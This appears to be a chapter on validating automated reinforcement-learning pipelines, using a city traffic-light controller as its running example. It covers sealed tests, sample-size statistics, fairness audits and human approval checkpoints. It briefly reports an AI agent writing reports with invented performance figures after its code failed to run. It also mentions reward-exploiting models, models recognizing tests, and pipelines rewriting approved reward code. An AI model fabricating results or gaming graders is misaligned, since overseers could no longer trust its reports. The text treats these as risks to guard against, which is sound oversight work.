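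The department therefore keeps some scenarios sealed. The pipeline can have access to the rule, for example that a junction must recover from a power cut, but not to which junction loses power or when. Engineers outside the project write the scenarios and run them under an account that the pipeline can't access, and the results go to the person who approves the release. If the team uses a failure in a sealed scenario to repair the policy, that scenario moves to the open set and someone writes a replacement.

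Test scenarios generated by the pipeline can repeat the errors in its training scenarios, even if they are kept hidden. For example, a language model that represents snow only as slow traffic will do so in both the training and the tests. A policy trained on those scenarios will pass, and 10,000 more tests from the same source would not reveal the error. Randomly dividing one batch of generated scenarios into a training set and a sealed set has the same flaw, because near copies end up in both.

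Using similar measures of danger in training and testing can cause the same problem. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) combines traffic data, past accidents and expert rules to generate driving scenarios, then ranks them with a risk score. Closely related risk terms also shape the reward in training. They cover distance to other vehicles, lane position, collisions and comfort, but not traffic lights. The policy would receive no penalty in training for driving through a red light at an empty junction, and testers using the ranking would have no reason to look for this behaviour.

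Sealed scenarios should therefore come from sources that the pipeline has never used. In the traffic project, these could be ambulance logs, fault reports and interviews with the police officers who direct traffic when the lights fail. A few scenarios should also run in a different simulator or on recorded street data, because no scenario can reveal that cars slide on snow if the simulator gives them perfect brakes.

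## How many tests a policy must pass when the pipeline picks the winner

Sealed scenarios stop the pipeline from fitting its candidates to the test, but the department still has to decide how many test runs to require. The number depends on how rare failures must be and on how many candidates had a chance to pass.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails on a proportion p of days, and the department simulates n independent days. The chance that a single day goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The department wants a test that a policy with an unacceptable p would pass only 5% of the time:

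(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. After 300 clean days, the department can rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the same formula to set test distances, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The vehicle fails the test if a hazardous event occurs before it completes the distance.

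The same arithmetic applies to audits by people. A reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no faults can rule out only fault rates above about 5%. If reviewers notice 80% of faults, ruling out a 1% rate takes 373 transcripts instead of 299. Audits that do find faults can also leave wide uncertainty. In Jia and colleagues' study, the AI judge disagreed with the human verdict on 19 of 128 episodes, so the true disagreement rate could be from about 10% to 22%.

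The bound holds only if the runs are random draws from the conditions the policy will meet in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that even covering every scenario on a list leaves the remaining risk unknown. The department therefore can't count its pairwise scenarios towards the 300 days.

Requiring a clean record can also reject a good policy. A policy that fails on one day in 1,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 days. The department could instead run 473 days and allow one failure. This rule is just as strict with bad policies, but the good policy would pass 92% of the time. The department has to choose the rule before testing, because extending the test after a failure gives bad policies extra chances to pass.

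### What the 275 million miles assume

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

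These figures apply when every mile carries the same independent risk, the car and its surroundings do not change, and no failure occurs. Kalra and Paddock call them a lower bound. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which about 96 people would die.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. But the Arizona news report *Data* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell and was struck by another vehicle. Counting that death, regardless of fault, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

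In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, software reliability researcher Strigini (2025) agrees that the RAND assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best-case check, since a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic. Evidence from before the road test can also change how many miles are needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated that 69 million clean miles are enough if engineers already have 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, but 476 million are needed if they have only 10% confidence.

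### A hundred chances to get lucky

Now suppose the pipeline submits 100 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and the department wants a rate below that. Each candidate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of passing 300 clean days, so about five will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰⁰ = 99%.

The pipeline will almost certainly have a winner with a perfect record, although none of the candidates is good enough.

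The department can hold the chance of any false pass to 5% by dividing the 5% equally among the candidates, a method called a Bonferroni correction. Each candidate's chance of a false pass can then be at most 0.05%. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.0005 shows that each candidate needs 757 clean days, or 75,700 in total. The correction works even if the candidates resemble each other or run on the same days.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for one policy | Clean runs for each of 100 candidates |
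|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,598 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 76,006 |

The requirement rises slowly with the number of candidates. With 200 candidates, it is 826 days for each. But that number has to include every candidate the pipeline tested, even those it discarded and left out of its report.

Luck inflates average scores as well. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces this "winner's curse" to studies of auctions for oil leases and distinguishes it from ordinary measurement error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) approximates the inflation from reporting the best of N variants as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the spread of the scores. The formula overstates the effect somewhat. If 200 equally good traffic policies each have a measured delay with a standard error of one second, it gives an inflation of 3.3 seconds, while the best policy will actually look about 2.7 seconds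 better than it is.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops that keep a change whenever the score rises, as Agent² does. Language models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds, with four new versions per round and the same test items throughout. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a program that optimizes prompts, starting from a prompt that was already good. With 16 items, its reported gains were 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. These experiments tested instructions, and trained policies might well do worse because chance events within each episode add more noise.

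### Testing only the winner

Another approach, which takes fewer tests, is to let the pipeline pick one candidate by any method and then test only that one on new scenarios withheld from the pipeline. The choice can't depend on those scenarios, so 299 days without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, however many candidates the pipeline rejected.

Hu and Tang tried a small version of this. They scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, which took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop and removed the average bias in the reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Confirming each change on a second set of items during the search did not lead to better final results than keeping every apparent improvement. Fresh tests are therefore useful for deciding whether to release a policy, but they may not help the pipeline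 find a better one.

The saving disappears if the pipeline can resubmit until something passes. If each of ten submissions has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one is as high as 40%. The department can cap submissions at ten and allow each a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which takes 528 clean days per submission.

The guarantee also depends on which test results the pipeline receives. If it receives only "fail", the next candidate can depend only on how many have failed so far. The ten candidates are then effectively fixed in advance, so the calculation holds even if all ten run on the same 528 days. If the pipeline receives the result for each day, it can adjust the policy to those days, and the guarantee no longer holds.

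The more often a test set is reused, the more data it needs. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the amount needed grows with the square root of the number of queries, so 100 times as many queries need about ten times the data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a reusable test set that analysts can query only through a program. In one version, the program returns the training score unless the test score is clearly different, in which case it returns the test score with some noise added. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses a reusable test set can handle grows only with the square of its size. The department can easily simulate new days, so it needs query limits mainly for scenarios that people write by hand.

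A repaired policy needs a completely new set of random test days, not just replacements for the days it failed. Suppose a candidate fails on 3 of 300 days, and engineers repair those faults and replace only those three days. The repaired policy will probably pass the other 297 because the old one did, so only the three new days add much evidence.

### Why random seeds matter

A random seed is a number that determines the chance events in a training run, such as the network's starting values. The same settings can produce a good policy with one seed and a bad one with another. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) let automatic tuners choose settings, then tested those settings on new seeds. On Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that must swing itself upward, one tuner's settings scored 71 on the tuning seed and 341 on the new seeds,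 where lower is better.

More tuning seeds helped only up to a point, and test results generally got worse beyond three, possibly because each tuner had a budget of only ten full training runs. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used far more computing and reported steadier conclusions with 100 seeds per setting than with three. Eimer and colleagues recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and reporting both sets along with the search space, budget and selection method.

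Reports also need enough runs. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), several confidence intervals based on 10 runs did not contain the true average, and an accurate estimate took about 30 runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that published medians from 5 to 20 runs could be far too high or too low. It recommends reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs and varies less than the median.

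The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms, but it can hide a dangerous result. If 19 seeds produce traffic policies with a 31-second delay and the twentieth causes gridlock with a 90-second delay, the interquartile mean is still 31 seconds. A safety report should therefore show the result for every seed. Even a test of 20 seeds without gridlock doesn't rule out a gridlock rate as high as 14% across seeds.

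For a single release, the department can test the exact policy it will install. Variation between random seeds becomes a safety problem when the pipeline retrains the policy automatically.

### Severity and automatic updates

An overall failure rate gives a minor delay the same weight as a blocked ambulance. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, so the total number of crashes is a poor measure of serious harm. Waymo therefore publishes separate rates for injury crashes (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers) and serious injury crashes (0.01, compared with 0.21). Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, still objects that combined figures can understate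 the importance of unusual cases.

For the traffic controller, a 1% limit would allow a grave failure three or four times a year. A limit of one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, is more reasonable, but demonstrating it takes 29,956 test days without such a failure. Accelerated testing can reduce that number. The department should rely on the shield to prevent conflicting green lights, because no realistic number of random test days could show that they never occur.

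Test results apply only to the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing. Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how much of the evidence from 69 million clean miles carries over to a new version. Engineers need no more miles if they are certain the new version is no worse, 19 million more if they are 99% confident, and 170 million more if they are 80% confident. An automated pipeline that retrains with a new seed gives little reason for 99% confidence, so the department should test each update as a new policy.

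### A release rule for the traffic controller

The department defines a bad day as one on which more than 10% of pedestrians wait over 90 seconds. On a grave day, an ambulance waits more than two minutes at a junction, or an approach with waiting vehicles gets no green light for 15 minutes. It then adopts this rule:

1. The pipeline may submit ten policies a year, including automatic updates. Each submission includes the shield and a log of every candidate tested. The chance of a false pass is at most 0.5% per submission and 5% per year.
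2. A separate team simulates 52,981 new days, drawn at random from traffic counts and ten years of weather, fault and ambulance records. At one minute per day, this takes about 22 hours on 40 processors.
3. The policy must have no grave days, which rules out a rate above one in 10,000.
4. It may have at most 470 bad days, which rules out a rate above 1%.
5. It must pass every handwritten sealed scenario. The pipeline receives only an overall pass or fail.
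6. The pipeline retrains the same set-up with 20 unused seeds and reports every result. If any of them causes gridlock, automatic updates stop until an engineer finds the cause.
7. The policy then runs three junctions for 60 days, and a grave day brings back the old timetables. Sixty clean days rule out only failure rates above about 5% at those junctions, so this step can reveal large errors in the simulator but not rare failures.

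The third requirement will reject some good policies. One that has a grave day only once in 100,000 days would still fail it about 41% of the time. The department accepts this because engineers should investigate any grave day before release.

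## Checking that the policy treats groups of people fairly

The release rule for the traffic controller counts bad days for the city as a whole, so a policy could pass it while making one district wait longer every day. Fairness matters whenever a policy's actions distribute waiting, money, care or risk among people, as when a controller sets traffic lights or a customer-support agent decides who gets a refund. It isn't a concern for a robot arm working alone in a locked cell.

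Suppose the pipeline retrains under the safety limits, and the department measures the new winner over a whole simulated year, weekends included. Mean delay falls from 40 seconds under the old timetables to 32, but one district gets worse:

| Mean delay | Share of traffic | Old timetables | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district | 20% | 45 s | 60 s |
| Rest of the city | 80% | 38.75 s | 25 s |
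| Whole city | 100% | 40 s | 32 s |

The second row follows from the other two, since (32 − 0.2 × 60) / 0.8 = 25. Four-fifths of drivers save nearly 14 seconds each, the other fifth lose 15, and the gap between the district and everyone else grows from about 6 seconds to 35. Whether this is unfair depends on which of the several definitions of fairness proposed by researchers is used.

### Three definitions for sequential decisions

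The simplest definition limits the gap between groups. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, write the training problem as

maximize J_R(π) subject to |J_a(π) − J_b(π)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups a and b.

J_a is the expected return for members of group a, and ε is the largest gap the designers accept. J_a and J_R can use different rewards. For example, a bank's reward is its profit, while applicants care about getting loans. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, warn against measuring fairness by the decision-maker's utility for each group, because it may not match what is good for the group.

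Two older definitions come from research on one-off predictions, and Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, carried them over to decision processes. Let ρ be what a person receives at one step, such as 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal. Demographic parity requires

E[ρ | a] = E[ρ | b],

where each average covers all the steps that the policy leads that group through, with later steps discounted. If the designers allow a tolerance ε, this is the gap rule again, apart from a constant factor. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who qualify:

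E[ρ | a, qualified] = E[ρ | b, qualified].

For loans, "qualified" means likely enough to repay. The bank may treat unqualified applicants however it likes.

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, compare actions instead of groups. Q\*(s, x) is the highest total reward available after taking action x in state s. Their rule is that

if Q\*(s, x) ≥ Q\*(s, y), the algorithm must choose x at least as often as y.

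The rule applies at every step, including while the algorithm is still learning. A company could not favor one pool of applicants over another until it knew that hiring from the favored pool was better for the company in the long run.

Jabbari and colleagues proved that this rule makes learning extremely slow. Their example is a corridor of n states in which one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the algorithm has reached the last state, it can't determine whether moving forward is better, so the rule requires it to choose at random, whereas an ordinary algorithm can keep trying to move forward. Reaching the end of a 21-state corridor by random choice takes 20 forward moves in a row, which requires about two million steps on average. With 41 states, it takes about two trillion.

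A looser version lets the algorithm favor a slightly worse action. Learning time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but still exponentially in 1/(1 − γ). With two actions and γ = 0.99, the bound on learning time includes a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Jabbari and colleagues proved that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable.

A pipeline that trains in a simulator can avoid most of this problem, because no real people wait at the lights while it explores. The bigger problem for the department is that the rule does not protect the district. Q\* comes from the reward function, so if the reward counts only total delay, keeping the main roads green has the higher value, and a policy that makes the district wait 60 seconds can comply fully. Jabbari and colleagues describe their rule as a minimal requirement.

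### Why people have to choose the definition

The definitions can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A would repay but only 40 in group B. A bank with perfect foresight lends to exactly those 120 people. This satisfies equal opportunity, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but not demographic parity, because the approval rates are 80% and 40%. If the bank instead approves the 60 best applicants from each group, it achieves demographic parity but turns away 20 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 20 in group B who will default. To satisfy both definitions, the bank must either make some loans that it knows will fail or make no loans.

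Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, makes the general point that common fairness measures cannot all hold at once when the groups' underlying rates differ. Choosing among them depends on what people are owed, and no quantity in the training problem determines that. A pipeline that can select its own fairness measure will tend to select the one that reduces reward the least.

Wen and colleagues' loan simulation illustrates the danger. They based it partly on US credit-score data and assumed that a refusal makes an applicant less able to repay later, for instance because the applicant turns to more expensive lenders. The limit on the gap was 0.10. For demographic parity, the results were:

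| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Limits the gap, but assumes that decisions don't change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Limits the gap and allows for those changes | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Gives everyone the same chance of a loan | 10.00 | 0 |

With equal opportunity, the third method cut the gap from 0.37 to 0.10 at no visible cost to the bank. An optimizer free to choose the fairness criterion would therefore pick equal opportunity, for a reason unrelated to fairness. Wen and colleagues set several parameters by hand, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real banks.

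A policy can be unfair even if it can't see which group anyone belongs to. The race-blind policy in the first row had by far the largest gap. Similarly, the traffic policy doesn't know who lives in the district, but that doesn't guarantee it treats them fairly.

Limiting the gap between groups has weaknesses. Wen and colleagues proved that in some decision processes no policy achieves exact parity, and that in others the best fair policy has to choose at random. Satija and colleagues point out that a policy can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. For example, the gap would be zero if every driver in the city waited 60 seconds. The department therefore also needs a limit on each group's outcome.

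### When fair decisions cause harm later

Early fairness research mostly examined decisions at a single moment. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to people afterwards. In their model of lending, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The expected change for someone who repays with probability p is

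75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at p = 0.8. Left alone, it lends only to people whose scores will rise on average.

Using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, led a bank to lend to so many black applicants with a low chance of repaying that the group's average score fell. Neither equal opportunity nor profit-seeking lowered it. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and demographic parity no longer lowered the group's average score. They also proved that neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is better in every setting.

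These results depend on the model. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal doesn't affect a person's score, whereas Wen and colleagues assume that it does damage. Fairness rules are also less likely to cause harm if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays. When people can predict outcomes well, Liu and colleagues suggest instead improving the disadvantaged group's outcome directly and capping what the decision-maker gives up. For example, the department could minimize the district's delay while keeping the city's average below 35 seconds.

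In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending model to many rounds. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that a bank that followed equal opportunity gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans than a profit-seeking bank did, but the gap in credit scores widened. Whether the group was better off depends on whether welfare is measured by loans or by credit scores.

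They also found that equal opportunity at every step does not produce equal opportunity overall. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the bank approves 50% of qualified applicants from both groups in the first year, and 90% from both in the second:

| Qualified applicants approved | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 | 150 of 300 |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 | 90 of 100 |
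| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The bank treated the groups equally each year, but most of group b applied in the bad year. Similarly, a traffic policy could give every district the same delay at each hour of the day and still give one district's residents longer delays on average if more of them travel at rush hour.

Traffic also has feedback. If the district's lights are slow, some drivers will avoid the district. Vehicle counts then fall, and because the pipeline uses those counts to measure demand, the next retraining gives the district even less green time. Delay per vehicle might still improve, because fewer vehicles are waiting. A simulator with fixed demand can't show this, so the department should track the number of trips as well as the delay.

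### The "Be Fair!" experiment

It would be convenient if people could simply tell a pipeline to be fair. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested this with AI agents that build prediction systems from raw data. The task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones equally well on light and dark skin. Each agent received a training set of more than 17,000 images labeled by skin tone, and one of four instructions:

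1. The basic instruction came from a dermatologist who wanted a model to classify lesions, and it did not mention fairness.
2. The second version added "Be fair towards skin tone."
3. The third also stated the measure: the difference in accuracy between light and dark skin should be as small as possible, without making the model worse overall.
4. The fourth also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

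The agents were AIDE, an early leader on a well-known benchmark for such agents, and Amazon's newer MLZero. Each ran seven times per instruction, with 20 search steps per run, for 56 runs in total. Richter and colleagues tested the resulting models on 656 separate images, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured quality by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random malignant image higher than a random benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They measured fairness by the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served skin tones. For comparison, they used three pipelines written by experts and the judgments of three dermatologists.

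Every pipeline that the agents built scored at least 10 points below the dermatologists on AUC. The expert pipelines were also better than the agents' in quality and fairness, and the agents' results varied much more from run to run. AIDE did better than MLZero and used about 6 million tokens (units of text that a language model processes), compared with MLZero's 86 million. More specific instructions did not make the results fairer.

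The code explains part of the failure. With the first two instructions, none of AIDE's 14 pipelines read the skin-tone column. When the instruction stated the measure, three of seven pipelines tracked fairness and tried to improve it, and with suggested methods all seven did. MLZero responded less, and even with suggested methods only two of its seven pipelines reweighted the skin-tone groups. Reweighting didn't help where the agents tried it, because the models were often close to guessing on the darkest skin.

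A software bug also kept some early AIDE runs from executing any pipeline, but the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures. Richter and colleagues fixed the bug for their experiment.

This exploratory study covers one task, and both agents used language models from 2025. Newer models would probably write better code. But both agents searched for the pipeline with the best predictive performance, so a fairer candidate had no advantage. The expert pipelines chose which saved model to keep based on both overall quality and the gap. They also differed from the agents' pipelines in other ways, so the experiment can't show how much this rule contributed.

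The study covers prediction, but the same selection problem arises in reinforcement learning. Agent² also selects on score alone, so a fairness request in its prompt would not affect which candidate it keeps. Reweighting can fail in reinforcement learning too. Counting the district's delays twice in the reward won't help if its junctions have no working detectors, because the policy still gets no data on the queues. Reinforcement learning also has the feedback problem, which doesn't arise with a fixed set of images. One advantage is that a simulator can record what happens to every simulated person.

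Narayanan tested eight commercial automated machine-learning tools on hiring data, and only a few showed any warning about bias. With most of them, users had to find and correct bias themselves.

### An audit for the traffic controller

The department's audit has five steps.

1. People name the groups. The department chooses its ten districts and, separately, drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians. It counts people instead of vehicles, because otherwise a bus with 40 passengers matters no more than a car with one. The pipeline can't change the list.
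2. An evaluator outside the pipeline measures average delay, the longest waits and the number of trips for each group. It does so in each scenario and over the whole year, because either view alone can hide a problem.
3. The department sets two limits. A district's mean delay may exceed that of the rest of the city by at most 10 seconds, and it may be at most 5% higher than under the old timetables. For the district in the example, the second limit is 47.25 seconds.
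4. The pipeline trains with these limits, for example by the Lagrangian method, and discards every candidate that breaks one.
5. The evaluator repeats the measurements after every update, always against the old timetables. If each update could add 5% to the previous version's delay, four updates could take the district from 45 seconds to almost 55.

The policy from the start of this section fails both limits. Suppose the pipeline retrains and produces a policy with a mean delay of 43 seconds in the district and 33 elsewhere. The city's average delay is then 0.2 × 43 + 0.8 × 33 = 35 seconds. This preserves five of the eight seconds gained earlier, and the district's delay is slightly shorter than before.

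A penalty in the reward would be a weaker choice for step 4. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a fairness penalty reduced the gap between groups by up to 50–60% compared with ordinary training. Even a 60% reduction would leave the district 14 seconds behind. A shield can't enforce the limits either, because they apply to averages and no single light change breaks them.

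If the pipeline learns on real streets, the limits have to hold during training too. Satija and colleagues show that this is possible if training starts from a policy that is already fair by some margin. The old timetables meet this condition, with a gap of about 6 seconds. The department might also want the policy to make up for earlier long waits, which requires a running total of waits for each district. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) explains that such totals grow without limit and make learning harder, and that giving older waits less weight keeps them bounded.

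The same audit works for language-model agents. A company can test for equal opportunity by running each customer-support scenario several times, changing only the customer's name or language, and comparing how often customers who are entitled to a refund receive one.

### Missing group data and small samples

An audit can't find a gap between groups if nobody recorded who belongs to each group. Richter and colleagues could not use the melanoma task in the agents' usual benchmark because its images have no skin-tone labels. The department knows where simulated trips begin, but its street detectors only count vehicles. It also has no record of which pedestrians walk slowly or use a wheelchair. It could collect this information through surveys, with consent, and use it only for the audit.

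Substitutes for group membership, such as a home address, make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose a district's vehicles have a 60-second delay and through traffic has a 25-second delay, but 30% of the vehicles labeled as the district's are really through traffic. The measured delay for the district is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 25 = 49.5 seconds, so the gap appears to be 24.5 seconds instead of 35.

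Small groups are a separate problem because the sample-size calculation for release tests applies to each group individually. A year of data may cover enough drivers but too few wheelchair users to detect anything but a very large gap. Greater precision also takes more data, and in Wen and colleagues' guarantee, halving the tolerance ε requires four times as many test runs.

Dividing people into more groups makes both problems worse. Ten districts, three ways of traveling and four times of day give 120 groups. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about six groups will appear to be treated unfairly even if none is. One of the learning bounds in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) grows with the square of the number of groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) offers algorithms for very many overlapping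 groups, but they can't make up for missing data. The department should set firm limits for a short list of groups and treat a large gap in any other group as a reason to collect more data before release.

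## Where a person must approve before the pipeline goes on

A person has to choose the safety limits, name the groups for the fairness checks and read the test results. An automated pipeline will continue without that person unless a checkpoint pauses it until they approve.

An approval applies only to the version of the files that the person reviewed. The software should compute a hash of the approved files, a short string that changes if anything in the files changes. Later stages should not run files with a different hash. Without this check, the pipeline could rewrite a reward function after a person had approved it.

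### Approving, supervising and reviewing afterwards

People can approve each step, supervise with the power to stop the work, or review the records afterwards. When approval is required, the work stops until someone gives it, whereas supervised work continues unless someone intervenes. In a later review, people can only repair the damage and change the next version.

The traffic policy makes a choice at each of 40 junctions every five seconds, or 691,200 choices a day, so nobody can approve them individually. An operator in a control room can supervise them and would notice a gridlocked junction, but would probably miss a four-second rise in a district's average delay over a year. A review of the records would show that rise.

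Human approval suits decisions that are rare, consequential and hard to reverse. An automated pipeline has only a handful of these. Requiring approval for more decisions can backfire, since a person who has to approve 200 candidates over a weekend will probably stop reading them.

### The task, the reward and the environments

The first checkpoint comes before any training, when changes take little work. The reviewer sees the original instruction next to the pipeline's interpretation of it, including every assumption that the language model added. For the traffic project, the reviewer should also see a list of what the simulator can measure but the task never mentions, such as pedestrian waits and ambulance delays. The reviewer then decides whether this is the task the department wants and whether it sets a limit on every harm the department cares about. The reviewer can reject the interpretation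 if a limit is missing or if nobody can justify one that is there. Training does not start until the reviewer approves. The reviewer should be someone responsible for the roads, because the engineer who runs the pipeline may not know the city's obligations to pedestrians.

Reward code is harder to review, because a formula can look reasonable and still have bad consequences. Showing the reviewer pairs of simulated days and asking which is better, before revealing the scores, helps to find these problems without reading code. For example, on one day vehicles wait 31 seconds on average and pedestrians at the main road wait 240. On another, vehicles wait 35 seconds and pedestrians 80. A reward that counts only vehicle delay scores the first day higher. If the reviewer prefers the second, the reward fails the review.

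Pipelines like Agent² rewrite the reward several times per run, so stopping for every version would remove much of the benefit of automation. The reviewer can instead approve a set of reward terms and bounds on their weights. The pipeline may then adjust the weights within those bounds, but it needs new approval to add a term. While it waits, it can keep training with the last approved reward.

For a language-model agent, the reviewer checks exactly what the grader receives and how it scores a correct solution, an agent that does nothing and a known exploit. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalize exploits and hiding the model's written reasoning from them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a grader fails any of these checks, the reviewer sends it back for repair, and the pipeline doesn't use it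 in the meantime.

At the environment checkpoint, the reviewer decides whether success in the simulator or sandbox predicts success outside it. The department's engineer compares simulated queues under the old timetables with recorded queues, and rejects the simulator if they differ by more than an agreed margin. Language-model training can involve hundreds or thousands of environments, too many for a person to inspect. Under OpenAI's guidelines, AI agents find and repair faulty environments and people review the training data, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn.

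Even if a reviewer finds no faults in a random sample of 60 from 655 environments, about 30 faulty ones could remain. The reviewer should see both the old and new versions of anything an agent repaired, because a repair can change the task. Environments that nobody has approved stay out of the training set, but approved ones can stay in use.

### Before a large run

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to assess the model's behavior and test its safeguards. The department can likewise train ten candidates before it trains 200. The reviewer then sees the trial results, the cost of the full run, and the conditions that would stop it, and decides whether the set-up is sound enough to scale up.

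OpenAI tightened its rules after a July 2026 security incident involving its models and another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, gives the fullest current description of a checkpoint before a large run. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough.

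The argument has to cover three kinds of protection. Developers train the model in ways that don't reward misbehavior, contain it in secure sandboxes, and monitor what it does. They also track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, with thresholds that block the run. Approval then works like this, by Bu's account:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
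3. The training team has to respond to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

The written dissent is probably the most useful of these steps for other organizations to copy. It takes one person a few days, and it gives senior reviewers a specific objection to consider instead of a document whose writers all want the run to start.

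A veto is much stricter than a majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, independently of the others. A majority vote would let the flaw through 21.6% of the time, but a veto would let it through only if all three missed it, which would happen 2.7% of the time. The veto also blocks more sound plans. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a sound plan 10% of the time, a veto would block it 27% of the time and a majority vote about 3%. These reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so their mistakes will overlap and the veto will protect less than these figures suggest.

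The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold the power alone. OpenAI's guidelines address the managers' incentives differently, by holding the senior leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

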